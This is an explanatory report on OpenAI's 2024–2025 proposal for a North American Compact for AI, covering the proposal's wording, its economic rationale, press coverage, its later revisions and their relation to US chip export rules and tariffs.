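# OpenAI's proposed North American Compact for AI

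## The November 2024 proposal

On 13 November 2024, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, proposed an agreement among countries called the North American Compact for AI. Countries of the Western Hemisphere would ease access to the money, supplies and skilled people that artificial intelligence (AI) needs. US allies elsewhere could join later, until the group was large enough to compete with China. *OpenAI's Infrastructure Blueprint for the US*, a four-page policy paper, describes the idea in three sentences (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI described it again in different words early in 2025.

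OpenAI began in 2015 as a research laboratory and became widely known when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its business depends on compute, the processing power that developers use to train AI models and run them for customers. Compute comes from specialised chips, which sit in data centres and use a lot of electricity. AI infrastructure includes the chips and data centres, as well as the power stations, transmission lines and data networks that support them. In 2024 chips and data centres were scarce, and OpenAI could not pay for many more with its own money. It was taking in a little over $3 billion a year and spending about $7 billion, according to The New York Times' *Behind OpenAI's audacious plan to make AI flow like electricity* (2024).

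### From fundraising to a coalition

The compact grew out of a search for foreign money, which explains some of its odder features. Late in 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, began pitching a multitrillion-dollar building programme to investors in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), chipmakers in Asia and officials in Washington. He originally planned for the UAE to pay for new chip factories, at up to $43 billion each. These would make chips cheaper and more plentiful, and OpenAI and others would put them into new data centres, some of them in the Gulf. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman in talks to raise funds for chips, AI initiative* (2024) relayed a Wall Street Journal estimate of $5 trillion to $7 trillion. OpenAI later denied ever considering projects on that scale and told The New York Times that it was exploring "hundreds of billions".

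Concern in Washington was more about the UAE than the price. Some White House officials and congressional leaders feared that AI infrastructure there would give China indirect access to American technology. US companies also needed approval under export controls, the rules on which countries may receive advanced chips and other sensitive goods. OpenAI therefore widened its talks to Europe and Canada, and Altman decided instead to build in the United States first to win over officials.

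In July 2024 Altman made the political case in a Washington Post article, "Who will control the future of AI?". He wrote that the world had to choose between an AI spread by the United States and its allies and an authoritarian one. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI' will defeat 'authoritarian AI'* (Ma, 2024) quotes him: "There is no third option." Axios (2024) details his four requests. He wanted better security against the theft of models and training data, and far more physical infrastructure, which he called "destiny when it comes to AI". He also wanted a "commercial diplomacy" that would settle how Washington meant to apply export controls and foreign investment rules to data centres abroad, and a body to set global norms, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency or on ICANN, which the US government set up in 1998 to standardise how people navigate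 the internet. He wrote that all of this would need a "U.S.-led global coalition".

GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* described the argument as familiar but the prescriptions as more detailed than before. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024) was more critical. The group, which lobbies Congress for safety rules, agreed with Altman on cybersecurity and export controls but thought the article did not address the whole problem. The November blueprint repeats the phrase "no third option" and the idea of infrastructure as destiny in its first two pages, but it omits the international institutions.

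By September, the likely backers of OpenAI's building plans included investors in Canada, Korea, Japan and the UAE, and the company's head of policy had already spoken to some in Canada, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Infrastructure Plan Aims to Spend Tens of Billions in US* (2024). In meetings with the US National Security Council, OpenAI's executives argued that a multinational coalition could compete with China's own infrastructure consortium and would bring the United States foreign capital that might otherwise go to China. The compact, named ten weeks later, relied on the same reasoning.

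The same month, Altman took a study called "Infrastructure Is Destiny" to the White House, which argued for American data centres of 5 gigawatts each. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pitched White House on Unprecedented Data Center Buildout* compared that load to the output of five nuclear reactors. The New York Times put the cost of each data centre at $100 billion, about twenty times that of the most powerful ones then running. Joe Dominguez, head of the power company Constellation Energy, told Bloomberg that he had heard of plans for five to seven such sites and that, "as an engineer", he did not believe they were feasible. Altman meanwhile published an essay on what he called the Intelligence Age, warning that without enough infrastructure AI would become a scarce resource "that wars get fought over", as Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) reported. He also told White House officials that China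 would work with the UAE if the United States did not.

None of this was specific to the Western Hemisphere. Two weeks before the launch, in an interview with Albergotti (2024), *Sam Altman's political 'guru' on the US election and democratic AI*, OpenAI's head of policy described the world as a set of circles with the United States in the middle. Next came the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Canada, then NATO and partners in Asia, and then "swing states" in Africa, the Middle East and elsewhere that would have to choose between Washington and Beijing. He did not mention Mexico or South America. On infrastructure, he discussed economic zones, a national transmission policy, compute for public use and a law in the spirit of the 1996 Telecommunications Act, but not a compact.

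### The launch

Chris Lehane took charge of OpenAI's global policy in August 2024. According to Lapowsky's *The "guerilla warrior" who taught OpenAI to fight*, he had worked in Bill Clinton's White House, helped the home-rental company Airbnb fight local housing rules and set up a political fund for the cryptocurrency industry. On 13 November, eight days after Donald Trump won the presidential election, Lehane presented the blueprint at an event on the growth of data centres at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

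His speech, which survives in CSIS's *Ensuring U.S. Leadership in AI* (2024), turned on what he called a compute gap. The United States was ahead of China, he said, but China was adding energy and spending heavily on chips, and America would need close to 50 gigawatts for AI by 2030. The blueprint asks the US government for five things:

1. AI economic zones, in which states and the federal government would speed up permits for AI infrastructure and for the solar, wind and nuclear plants that power it.
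2. A National Transmission Highway Act, on the scale of the 1956 law behind the interstate highways, to authorise and fund power lines, data cables and gas pipelines.
3. Government backstops, meaning promises to buy energy and other measures that lower the credit risk for private investors in costly power projects.
4. The North American Compact for AI.
5. Use of the US Navy's nuclear expertise, gained on about 100 small reactors in submarines, to help build civilian ones.

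The compact is the only one of the five items that needs other governments' consent. The rest are up to Congress, federal agencies and the states, and Lehane looked for support there. When a reporter asked whom he was talking to in the Trump camp, he said OpenAI had spent "a lot of time" with people on both sides, including some around the president-elect, and that infrastructure cut across party lines.

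### What the three sentences contain

OpenAI proposed a compact "among the countries of the Western Hemisphere", a broader group than the name suggests. In trade policy, "North America" usually means the United States, Canada and Mexico, whereas the Western Hemisphere, as American diplomats use the term, has thirty-five independent states. These include Brazil, as well as Cuba and Venezuela, both under US sanctions at the time. OpenAI wrote elsewhere in the blueprint of an AI "shaped by democratic values", but it set no political test for membership of the compact and named no members.

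These countries would "streamline access to capital, supply chains and talent" to support AI infrastructure and "a robust AI ecosystem". This would mean removing obstacles, without requiring anyone to supply anything. We can only infer which obstacles OpenAI had in mind. For capital, the obvious candidate is the screening of foreign investment, since Bloomberg had reported in September that the US committee responsible for it might scrutinize OpenAI's plans. For supply chains, the obstacles would include customs rules and export controls, and for talent, visas. The list omits energy, which OpenAI called critical "above all" to the American lead. The blueprint treated energy as something to build at home, through the zones, the transmission act, the backstops and the Navy.

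Under the proposal, the collaboration could expand "over time" to "a global network of US allies and partners". OpenAI's one example is "a Gulf Cooperation Council with the UAE and others in that region", which would set up AI data centres with "appropriate measures to safeguard technology". A Gulf Cooperation Council has existed since 1981, with the UAE among its six members, and it is hard to tell whether OpenAI meant that body, a new one for AI or simply the region. The example stands out because the compact is named for North America, yet the UAE is the only country the passage names apart from the United States and China. Altman had begun looking for money in the UAE a year earlier, and the phrase about safeguards addresses the objection he had met in Washington.

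OpenAI ended the passage by stating the purpose: "The resulting economic bloc would be sized to compete" with China's "AI infrastructure alliances". This appears to mean the bloc after the expansion, which implies that the hemisphere alone would not be enough. OpenAI did not say which alliances it meant or how big they were, so it is unclear how large the bloc would need to be. The closest figure is in the blueprint's introduction, where OpenAI mentioned an estimated $175 billion in global funds that could go to American-backed or Chinese-backed projects.

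Lehane described the compact more loosely in his speech. He called it the "North American AI Compact" and presented it as a way to work with "likeminded allies" in support of "the American vision for AI". He said it could make "our supply lines more resilient" and would counter "the autocratic bloc that China is organizing". He didn't mention the Western Hemisphere, the Gulf, capital or talent. His version was about allies from the start, whereas the written proposal starts from geography and brings in allies later.

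There was time for three questions, and none concerned the compact. The closest came from an audience member who worked for the Air Force and asked about bringing in skilled people from the rest of the world. Lehane talked about the H-1B, the American visa for specialised workers, and about using it to draw talent to regions that the technology boom had passed by, which the United States can do alone. He did not mention that the blueprint he had just presented included an international agreement on talent.

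OpenAI's proposal leaves out most of what makes an agreement. Besides not listing members, it doesn't specify a legal form, and the word "compact" doesn't clarify this because Americans use it both for agreements between US states and for their pacts with some Pacific island countries. The proposal provides no institution to run the arrangement and no budget, and it sets no obligations that could be enforced. It also doesn't explain how the compact would relate to the USMCA, the trade agreement among the United States, Mexico and Canada that has been in force since 2020. Some of these omissions are normal for a short lobbying paper, and the other four proposals also lack cost estimates. But the blueprint describes its transmission act in enough detail for a senator to start drafting it, while the compact was too undefined for a foreign ministry to accept or reject.

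### How the press read it

Journalists interpreted the "North American" agreement among the countries of a hemisphere in different ways. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, saw the blueprint before the launch. Its article, *OpenAI's new policy blueprint for AI imagines a role for government*, covers the compact in one sentence, in which the compact itself would form the "economic bloc" against China, and does not mention the later expansion.

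OpenAI proposed a compact among countries in the Western Hemisphere, and Fox News' *US, China in battle over who will win AI innovation* reported it that way. A narrower reading spread from Bloomberg, whose story ran in India as NDTV's *OpenAI Says US Allies Should Partner On AI To Take On China* (2024) and said "the US and neighbouring countries" would form the compact. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Proposes US-Led Global Alliance to Build AI Infrastructure* repeated this and credited Bloomberg, while the trade publication Data Center Dynamics wrote of "the US and its neighbors". This is a sensible guess given the compact's name, but OpenAI had not written it, and it reduces the number of countries from thirty-five to about three.

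Other outlets left out geography. GigaLaw, a legal digest, described a compact "allowing U.S. allies to collaborate" in *OpenAI Outlines Proposal for Fewer Regulations to Incentivize New Projects*. American City & County, a magazine for local governments, also described the United States teaming up with allies, which is close to what Lehane said on stage. By 1 December, *How Could the US AI Infrastructure Blueprint by OpenAI Work?* (Clark, 2024) was describing the compact as a way to "encourage collaboration across Western nations". A compact of allies, unlike one of neighbours, might include Japan and Korea, whose investors OpenAI had been courting.

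There was little comment on the compact's merits. The day after the launch, Semafor's *OpenAI releases blueprint detailing what the US needs* picked out the Navy's reactors as the most intriguing idea and did not mention the compact. The analysts in PYMNTS's *An OpenAI Push for 'Digital Enterprise Zones' May Supercharge US AI Development* discussed only the economic zones. Clark gathered opinions from industry on permits, state politics and nuclear power. One interviewee, Jason Hishmeh of the software firm Varyence, said that infrastructure would not be enough to stay ahead of China and that the country must also "foster global collaborations", as though the blueprint had not proposed any. None of this coverage includes support or opposition from the Canadian, Mexican or any other government in the hemisphere.

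## The economic argument for an allied bloc

OpenAI made its case for the compact in pieces, in several papers and a speech between September 2024 and January 2025. Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. Compute decides which country leads in AI.
2. Producing compute takes chips, data, energy and talent.
3. About $175 billion in global funds is waiting for projects to invest in.
4. Money that US-backed projects fail to attract will go to China-backed ones.
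5. The United States and its allies should therefore ease access to one another's resources and build on a scale that matches China.

Most of the urgency comes from the claim about China-backed projects. If the money could just as easily go to a French data centre or a Texan wind farm, a slow American response would do the United States some harm but would not strengthen China.

### Compute and chips

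Compute matters a great deal, but it does not decide the contest alone. Brookings' *The role of policies on technology and AI for innovation* (2025), a think-tank chapter on AI and the USMCA, gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese model built with fewer advanced chips and at a fraction of the cost of comparable models. *Chipping In* (Schwanen, 2026), a commentary for Canada's C.D. Howe Institute, describes companies competing to get the same performance from less compute. It also reports that North American demand for computing capacity exceeds supply, and that rents for data centre space have risen by about 67 per cent in four years. Companies would be unlikely to pay these rents if better engineering could replace hardware.

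Chips are a bigger problem for the November version of the compact. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes over 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, according to Brookings, and Taiwan is not in the Western Hemisphere. An agreement among the hemisphere's countries could help with assembling servers and mining raw materials, but it could not secure these chips, which are the scarcest part. TSMC has since expanded in Arizona without any compact. *Global FDI up 14% in 2025* (2026), from the UN's trade and development agency, UNCTAD, lists five TSMC projects there, worth $97 billion in total, among the ten largest foreign investments announced in 2025.

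### Where the $175 billion comes from

The figure first appears in OpenAI's *Infrastructure is Destiny* (2024). The company gave this study to government officials after a White House meeting that Altman attended, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pitched White House on need of massive 5GW data center buildout*. A footnote cites two industry reports and Preqin, which tracks private investment funds, and lists the filters used to calculate the sum. OpenAI counted infrastructure funds in energy, renewable energy, telecommunications and utilities, and none of the filters mentions AI. The money is still relevant because data centres need power stations and some telecommunications funds buy data centres, but fund managers could also spend it on wind farms, gas networks or phone masts.

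Over the next four months, OpenAI changed its description of the money but not the sum. In September it said the money was in "global infrastructure funds waiting to be committed", and OpenAI (2024) used almost the same words on 4 November in comments to a US telecommunications agency. Nine days later, the blueprint shortened this to "global funds", and Lehane told his audience that the capital was looking to invest in AI infrastructure. In January 2025, OpenAI's Economic Blueprint, *AI in America* (2025), described the money as "awaiting investment in AI projects".

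The $175 billion figure is plausible as a count of infrastructure money. Preqin (2025) put the uninvested money in all infrastructure funds at $333.9 billion at the end of 2024, so OpenAI's filters would have included about half. But renewable energy made up 47 per cent of the infrastructure deals that Preqin recorded that year, which suggests that much of the money would have gone there if no more data centres had been built.

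The $175 billion is also small beside what the largest technology companies now spend. Amazon planned capital spending of $220 billion for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. Together that is roughly $740 billion, of which $175 billion would cover about 24 per cent, or 86 days of spending. Even this overstates what the funds can contribute, because managers can spend the $175 billion only once, whereas the companies planned to spend $740 billion in a single year. In the year to September 2024, infrastructure funds of all kinds called in $92.9 billion from their investors, about an eighth of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026. The $175 billion looked more impressive when OpenAI first used the figure, because the companies were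 spending far less then.

So far these funds have not been the largest builders' main source of money. A Julius Baer analyst told The National (2026) in August that he had seen few examples of private infrastructure funds financing the biggest cloud companies, though they had backed smaller developments and power supply. Banks, institutional investors and private lenders provided most of the outside capital. Goldman Sachs' *Private Markets Are Expected to Have a Growing Role* (2026) forecasts $5.3 trillion of capital spending by the large technology companies from 2025 to 2030, and expects bond investors to become warier of lending more to the same few borrowers. If so, infrastructure funds, which had almost $400 billion uninvested in September 2025, may provide a larger share of the money.

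### Power, jobs and revenue

Lehane gave several other figures in his speech and attributed them to a report OpenAI had shared with officials. They only partly match the September study.

| | Lehane, November 2024 | OpenAI's study, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Power needed by 2030 | Close to 50 gigawatts | About 47 gigawatts of added capacity |
| Construction jobs at a 5-gigawatt site | 17,000 | 14,000 |
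| Other jobs | 40,000 "in and around" the site | 4,000 on site, and 28,000 to 45,000 elsewhere once it is running |
| Money each year | $20 billion in revenue | $40 billion in revenue, adding $16 billion to $20 billion to a state's GDP |

The 47 gigawatts is a Goldman Sachs estimate of what the growth of all US data centres would require, not just those running AI. Lehane's $20 billion appears to be the study's GDP figure, mislabelled. OpenAI expected a 5-gigawatt site to cost $100 billion. At that rate, 47 gigawatts would cost about $940 billion, and the $175 billion would pay for fewer than two sites. Funds usually borrow on top of their investors' money, so the $175 billion could pay for more, but still only part of the total.

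The job estimates come from an input-output model, which traces how spending in one industry becomes orders and wages in others. OpenAI ran it for twelve states and called the results "intentionally low" because they left out new power plants and chip factories. But such models normally assume that workers are available and don't account for what the electricians and engineers would otherwise be doing, which pushes the estimates up. The 4,000 permanent on-site jobs are the firmest part of the forecast, at $25 million of investment each.

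### More than two destinations

OpenAI applied Altman's phrase "no third option" to investment as well as technology, but the investment figures for 2025 do not suggest a choice between two countries. Foreign investors announced more than $270 billion of new data centre projects, according to UNCTAD. In the first three quarters, France attracted $69 billion, the United States $29 billion and South Korea $21 billion, followed by Brazil, Spain, Thailand, India, Italy, Malaysia and Norway. China was not in the top ten. The largest project was a $43 billion campus in France, announced by MGX, a UAE investment company.

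These figures cover announced projects, not completed ones, and exclude what companies build at home, which is most of the American and Chinese total. They also record where a project is, not who backs it. OpenAI's claim was about US-backed and China-backed projects, and a French campus full of American chips might count as US-backed. Chinese investors did announce $28 billion of data centres abroad in 2025, compared with $74 billion from American investors, so the rivalry is real. But if every project without Chinese backing counts as US-backed, the claim is true by definition and gives an investor in Paris or Seoul no reason to join an allied bloc.

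Governments also restrict where capital can go. UNCTAD's *World Investment Report 2026* found that 52 economies now screen foreign investment for national security, twice as many as in 2016, and that some also control what their own investors may fund abroad. Capital that the United States fails to attract therefore cannot move freely to China, and is more likely to go to another allied country or a different kind of infrastructure, or to stay uninvested for a while.

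### Which Chinese alliances?

The blueprint mentioned "AI infrastructure alliances" without naming any, and the September study describes three candidates. The first is the Digital Silk Road, China's programme of digital projects abroad. OpenAI attributed 155 AI-related projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017 to the programme, although Beijing did not launch it until 2015. The second is the Luban Workshops, which had opened 30 vocational training centres in 25 countries by 2023. The third is the "Safe City" and "Smart City" systems that Huawei, Hikvision and other Chinese companies supply for traffic control and policing.

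These programmes give China influence, and a city that buys its cameras and software from Huawei may find it hard to switch. But the programmes are separate deals between China or its companies and individual customers. The customers do not pool capital or share compute with one another, so the deals hardly amount to an alliance.

China's greater strength is its expansion of electricity capacity at home. It added 429 gigawatts in 2024, about a third of total US capacity, according to OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025). OpenAI's *Seizing the AI opportunity* (2025), published a month later, warned that keeping the American lead would take "far more electricity than the US can currently provide". A bloc would not need to be very large to outdo the Luban Workshops, but to match China's power stations it would need an agreement on energy, which the compact does not include.

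### Who would gain

OpenAI has been inconsistent about where the money should be invested. Lehane wanted to bring it "into this country". The Economic Blueprint first warns about funds that the United States fails to attract, then eight pages later describes channelling them into projects "around the world". The location matters to a partner country. If a Canadian pension fund invests in a Texan data centre, it earns a return, but the building work, local taxes and legal authority over the computers stay in Texas. OpenAI later leaned towards investment in the United States, telling the Department of Energy that countries putting money into Stargate, its data centre programme, "are investing in America".

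An obvious objection is that OpenAI was asking governments to lower its own costs. It buys huge amounts of compute, and in 2024 it was losing money while Microsoft and Alphabet could pay for data centres out of their profits. Easier access to foreign capital would therefore have helped OpenAI more than them. Maginative's *AI in America*, a trade-press article on the January blueprint, noted that the proposed economic zones would bring public funding and lighter regulation to AI companies, including OpenAI. OpenAI went further in *Electrons Are Destiny*, where it called AI companies "natural demand anchors" and asked for federal loan guarantees to help them buy American-made chips, which would leave taxpayers to cover the loss if a borrower could not pay.

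The best reply is that OpenAI's interest in the argument does not make it wrong, and that others also need compute and capital. New data centres can serve any customer who rents space in them. Schwanen writes that limited access to compute holds back AI in Canada, and that large companies' scale benefits smaller ones. The biggest builders also now need outside money. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more cash than their operations brought in during the third quarter of 2026. The compact therefore would not have benefited OpenAI alone. The reply is weaker on how the gains would be shared. For the economic zones, OpenAI suggested that states offering subsidies could reserve some of the new compute for their public universities. It attached no such condition to the compact, so a partner country was not promised compute in return for its capital.

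### What Canada and Mexico could bring

The narrower, three-country reading of the compact has a reasonable economic basis. Canada gets most of its electricity from hydropower, mines copper, nickel and uranium, and has universities in Toronto, Montreal and Edmonton that helped develop modern AI. Alberta advertises its power supply and its cold climate, which cuts cooling costs, and encourages large data centres to bring their own generators. Canada also has investors with capital, who announced $25 billion of data centres abroad in 2025, according to UNCTAD, including a $16 billion project in France by Brookfield, an asset manager.

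Canada is short of compute too. In 2024 its government launched a C$2 billion strategy to expand domestic capacity, partly so that sensitive data would remain under Canadian law. A compact that drew Canadian investment to the United States would work against that strategy unless it also gave Canadians access to the computing capacity they funded.

Mexico's main asset is manufacturing. Its factories assemble servers for the American market, and the government has made semiconductors a priority of its industrial strategy. Brookings also sees an opportunity to train technical workers there at lower cost. Mexico is much further behind on AI policy. It never carried out a strategy drawn up in 2018, and legislators have introduced more than 60 AI bills without passing one. Foreign investment in Mexico rose 16 per cent to $44 billion in 2025, but UNCTAD found that the value of new projects in supply-chain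 industries, such as electronics and cars, fell by half.

The USMCA already does part of what a compact among the United States, Canada and Mexico would do. Its digital trade chapter generally prevents the governments from blocking business data at the border or requiring companies to keep their computers in the country, with exceptions for legitimate public policy. Its rules on temporary entry let Canadians and Mexicans in about sixty professions work in the United States on renewable permits that, unlike H-1B visas, have no annual cap. The list of professions, which comes from the 1994 agreement that the USMCA replaced, includes engineers and computer systems analysts but not the electricians that data centres need.

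A compact could have updated these rules. Brookings suggests using the scheduled review of the USMCA, rather than a new agreement, to simplify visas for technology workers, set common AI guidelines and cooperate more closely on semiconductors. Schwanen raises the possibility of a North American spot market, where small companies could buy compute at short notice for work that does not involve sensitive data.

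A compact might have made the most difference to chips and capital. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that gave 18 allies, including Canada but not Mexico, easier access to advanced American chips. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, but a compact could have put Canada and Mexico on the same terms. Washington already exempts some Canadian investors from part of its screening of foreign investment, and could have extended this to Mexicans. However, both obstacles are American rules, which the United States could remove on its own.

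## How the proposal changed in early 2025

OpenAI rewrote the compact twice in the four months after the launch. On 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump took office, its Economic Blueprint proposed a "Compact for AI" among "US allies and partner nations" and no longer mentioned North America or the Western Hemisphere. OpenAI made a smaller change on 13 March, in a filing to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was collecting advice for a national AI plan. The filing repeats most of the January wording (Lehane, 2025).

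| | November 2024 | 13 January 2025 | 13 March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | North American Compact for AI | Compact for AI | Compact for AI |
| Members | Countries of the Western Hemisphere | US allies and partner nations | US allies and partner nations |
| What members share | Easier access to capital, supply chains and talent | Easier access to capital and supply chains | Easier access to capital and supply chains |
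| Security conditions | None for members; safeguards for technology in Gulf data centres | "Some common security standards" | "Some common standards to safeguard data centers and the technology" |
| Expansion | A global network of US allies and partners, with the Gulf as the example | A global network of US allies and partners | A global network of US allies and partners |
| Stated rival | China's AI infrastructure alliances | China's AI infrastructure alliances | China's AI infrastructure alliances |

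From January, the compact starts with US allies and partner nations and expands into a network of US allies and partners, which is nearly the same group, so the expansion is hard to follow. OpenAI probably kept the old sentence about growth when it changed the one about initial membership.

The compact no longer covered talent, although the Economic Blueprint still listed it with chips, data and energy among the "keys to winning on AI". The Blueprint's proposals on talent were domestic, such as training programmes and a national education strategy. OpenAI (2025) reissued the Blueprint on 20 February, adding ideas for training electricians and heating technicians but leaving the compact unchanged.

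The security standards were the first obligation OpenAI attached to membership. In November it had asked for safeguards only in the Gulf. In January it said every member would have to accept some, and in March Lehane specified what they would protect. He still didn't say who would write the standards or check that members followed them.

### Cars and safety standards

Most of the Economic Blueprint concerns American domestic policy, and its main analogy is the car. OpenAI wrote that Europeans invented the car, but Britain held it back with the Red Flag Act of 1865, which required someone to walk ahead of each vehicle with a flag. Another rule limited cars to four miles an hour. American officials instead improved the roads, and the federal government planned highways for the whole country. OpenAI concluded that Washington should likewise replace a patchwork of state AI laws with national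 rules.

The car industry also offers a precedent for a North American compact, though OpenAI did not use it. In 1965 the United States and Canada agreed to let carmakers ship vehicles and parts across the border duty-free. The two countries' factories, later joined by Mexico's, grew into a single industry.

Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI called for a "US-led international coalition" to work on shared safety standards. The coalition is part of OpenAI's plans for regulating frontier models, the most capable AI systems, and is meant as an alternative to differing state and foreign regulations. It is separate from the compact, which also involves allies and standards but deals with money, supply chains and the protection of data centres. OpenAI did not say whether the same countries would join both. The coalition restores part of what Altman had asked for in July 2024 and the November blueprint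 had left out.

### The AI diffusion rule

On the day OpenAI published the Economic Blueprint, the outgoing Biden administration announced its own way of sorting allies and partners. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule, required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. The bureau, which is part of the Commerce Department, then made exceptions according to the destination:

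- **Top tier:** the United States and 18 allies, including Canada, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally buy the chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. The bureau chose places whose governments had measures to stop chips from being diverted, and where it expected companies to use AI in ways that served shared security interests.
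- **Middle tier:** all countries in neither of the other groups. The bureau would normally approve licences up to a national cap, and companies that met strict security requirements could apply to buy more.
- **Bottom tier:** Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The existing near-ban on these chips continued.

The bureau listed Canada by name, the only country in the hemisphere to join the United States in the top tier. It did not list Mexico, which is under no arms embargo and so fell into the middle tier. The Digital Insider's *US slams brakes on AI Diffusion Rule, hardens chip export curbs* also places Mexico there. Brazil was in the middle tier too, and Cuba and Venezuela were in the bottom one. The compact OpenAI had proposed two months earlier would have had members in all three tiers.

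The cap for a middle-tier country from 2025 to 2027 was about 50,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that many chips would need about 70 megawatts. This is less than 2 per cent of the power of one of the 5-gigawatt sites that Altman had promoted to the White House.

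The rule did not restrict sales to allies like Canada, as The Logic, a Canadian business news site, reported, but it did limit what Canadian buyers could do with the chips. The legal text, which survives in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), required buyers in the top tier to promise not to pass the chips to anyone outside it without American approval. They also could not rent out computing power to companies from outside the tier for training the most advanced closed models. A Canadian company would have needed American approval to move its own chips to a data centre in Monterrey. A Mexican company could not avoid the restrictions by opening a subsidiary in Toronto, because the exception depended on where the parent company had its headquarters.

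Two provisions would have made a three-country pact easier. The bureau exempted private manufacturers that import chips to build products for customers outside the bottom tier, so Mexican factories could have gone on assembling AI servers, and in far greater numbers than Mexico was allowed to keep. A middle-tier government could also as much as double its cap by giving Washington security assurances. The common standards in the January compact might have counted as such assurances, but OpenAI did not suggest this, and the Economic Blueprint does not mention the rule.

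### OpenAI's plan for a larger top tier

In March, Lehane proposed keeping the rule's three tiers but moving many more countries into the top one. Countries could join that tier if they committed to "democratic AI principles" and posed a low risk of diverting chips. The middle tier would hold only countries with a history of letting chips or other American technology reach the bottom tier. Middle-tier countries could move up by adopting the principles and controlling chips better. He also proposed removing national caps on computing power.

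The categories leave out a country that has a clean record on chips but refuses to commit to the principles, since it would qualify for neither the top tier nor the middle one. The US government would define the principles, so it would presumably decide such cases too. Mexico could have reached the top tier under this plan if it had committed to the principles and the US government was satisfied with its customs controls.

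OpenAI now wanted U.S. allies as customers as well as suppliers. Lehane described foreign countries in sales terms. The "Total Addressable Market" was the whole world except China and its few allies, and the "Serviceable Addressable Market" was the countries that preferred to build on democratic technology. The aim was to bring as many of these countries as possible to American AI.

The compact appears later in the same filing, in the chapter on infrastructure. Lehane did not connect it to the tiers, but the two overlap considerably. For the top tier, he wanted to encourage capital to cross borders, protect supply chains by keeping the manufacturers' exemption, and coordinate security controls among governments. The compact likewise consists of measures on capital, supply chains and common standards. He may have meant the compact's members to come from the top tier, or he may simply have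 copied the compact from the January document.

The distinction would have mattered to a partner government because Washington writes and can change a list of tiers alone, while a compact would give the other members at least some say. The tier plan would also require much more than "some common standards". Lehane suggested that data centres in top-tier countries should have no Chinese-made equipment, such as Huawei's AI chips, and no ties to the armed forces or intelligence services of bottom-tier countries. Companies from the top tier would have to keep control of the data centres. He also wanted Washington to coordinate worldwide bans on Huawei chips.

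In exchange, these countries would get American chips without a national cap, which is more than OpenAI had offered partners in either earlier version. The filing offers less on capital. Lehane replaced the estimate of $175 billion in funds awaiting investment with "hundreds of billions", and endorsed a sovereign wealth fund, government purchases and tax credits to direct money to infrastructure in the United States.

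### The end of the rule

The Trump administration chose to drop the tiers rather than enlarge the top one. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security told enforcement officials not to apply the AI diffusion rule (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). It argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The bureau promised a formal repeal and a replacement.

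Neither had followed by the summer of 2026. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the announcement had only begun the process of repeal. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO also found that the order not to enforce the rule was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The bureau sent a new rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The exception for top-tier countries was still in the federal regulations on 7 August, according to eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, so Canada kept its privileges on paper.

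Because nobody was enforcing the caps, Canada and Mexico were in practice on similar terms again, which removed one obstacle to a North American pact. The lack of enforcement also made the offer in Lehane's plan to lift the caps less valuable.

### Tariffs and the missing explanation

Relations among the three North American governments worsened during these months. On 25 November 2024, twelve days after the launch of the compact, Trump threatened a 25 per cent tariff on all goods from Canada and Mexico, citing migration and drugs. He ordered the tariffs on 1 February 2025, with a rate of 10 per cent for Canadian energy, and postponed them two days later. They took effect on 4 March. Canada retaliated, and Ontario briefly added a 25 per cent surcharge to the electricity it sells to three American states. Trump soon exempted goods that met the USMCA's rules, but on 12 March, the day before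 the date on Lehane's filing, he imposed tariffs on steel and aluminium from all countries.

OpenAI removed "North American" from the proposal in January, almost three weeks before Trump signed the tariff orders. The orders would have made a compact to ease supply chains across the continent awkward to propose, but they came too late to have caused the change. The threat of tariffs could have caused it, as could Trump's talk of making Canada the fifty-first state, but there is no direct evidence for either.

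OpenAI has given no known reason for the rewording. It did not explain the change in the Economic Blueprint, which it called "a living document", or in the March filing, so any account of its motives is inference. The company may have adjusted its language to match a rule the government was preparing, which was based on trust rather than geography. It may have dropped talent from the proposal because of the incoming administration's hostility to immigration. A simpler and perhaps more likely explanation is that the original name never suited the proposal. Lehane had spoken of "likeminded allies" at the launch, the chips came mainly from Taiwan, and OpenAI had been courting investors in Japan, Korea and the UAE. The January text describes the coalition OpenAI had been seeking since the previous summer.

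### Reactions to the Economic Blueprint

Early press coverage discussed the Economic Blueprint as a whole but not the compact. Albergotti (2025), in *OpenAI outlines how the US could lead the global AI race*, thought the proposals made practical sense because a modern power grid would be worth having even if AI fell short of expectations. He expected a hard fight over public money, since many Americans think developing AI is a bad idea. Nover (2025), writing for GZERO Media, focused more on the timing, noting that Altman had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and that OpenAI was now making specific demands of the new administration.

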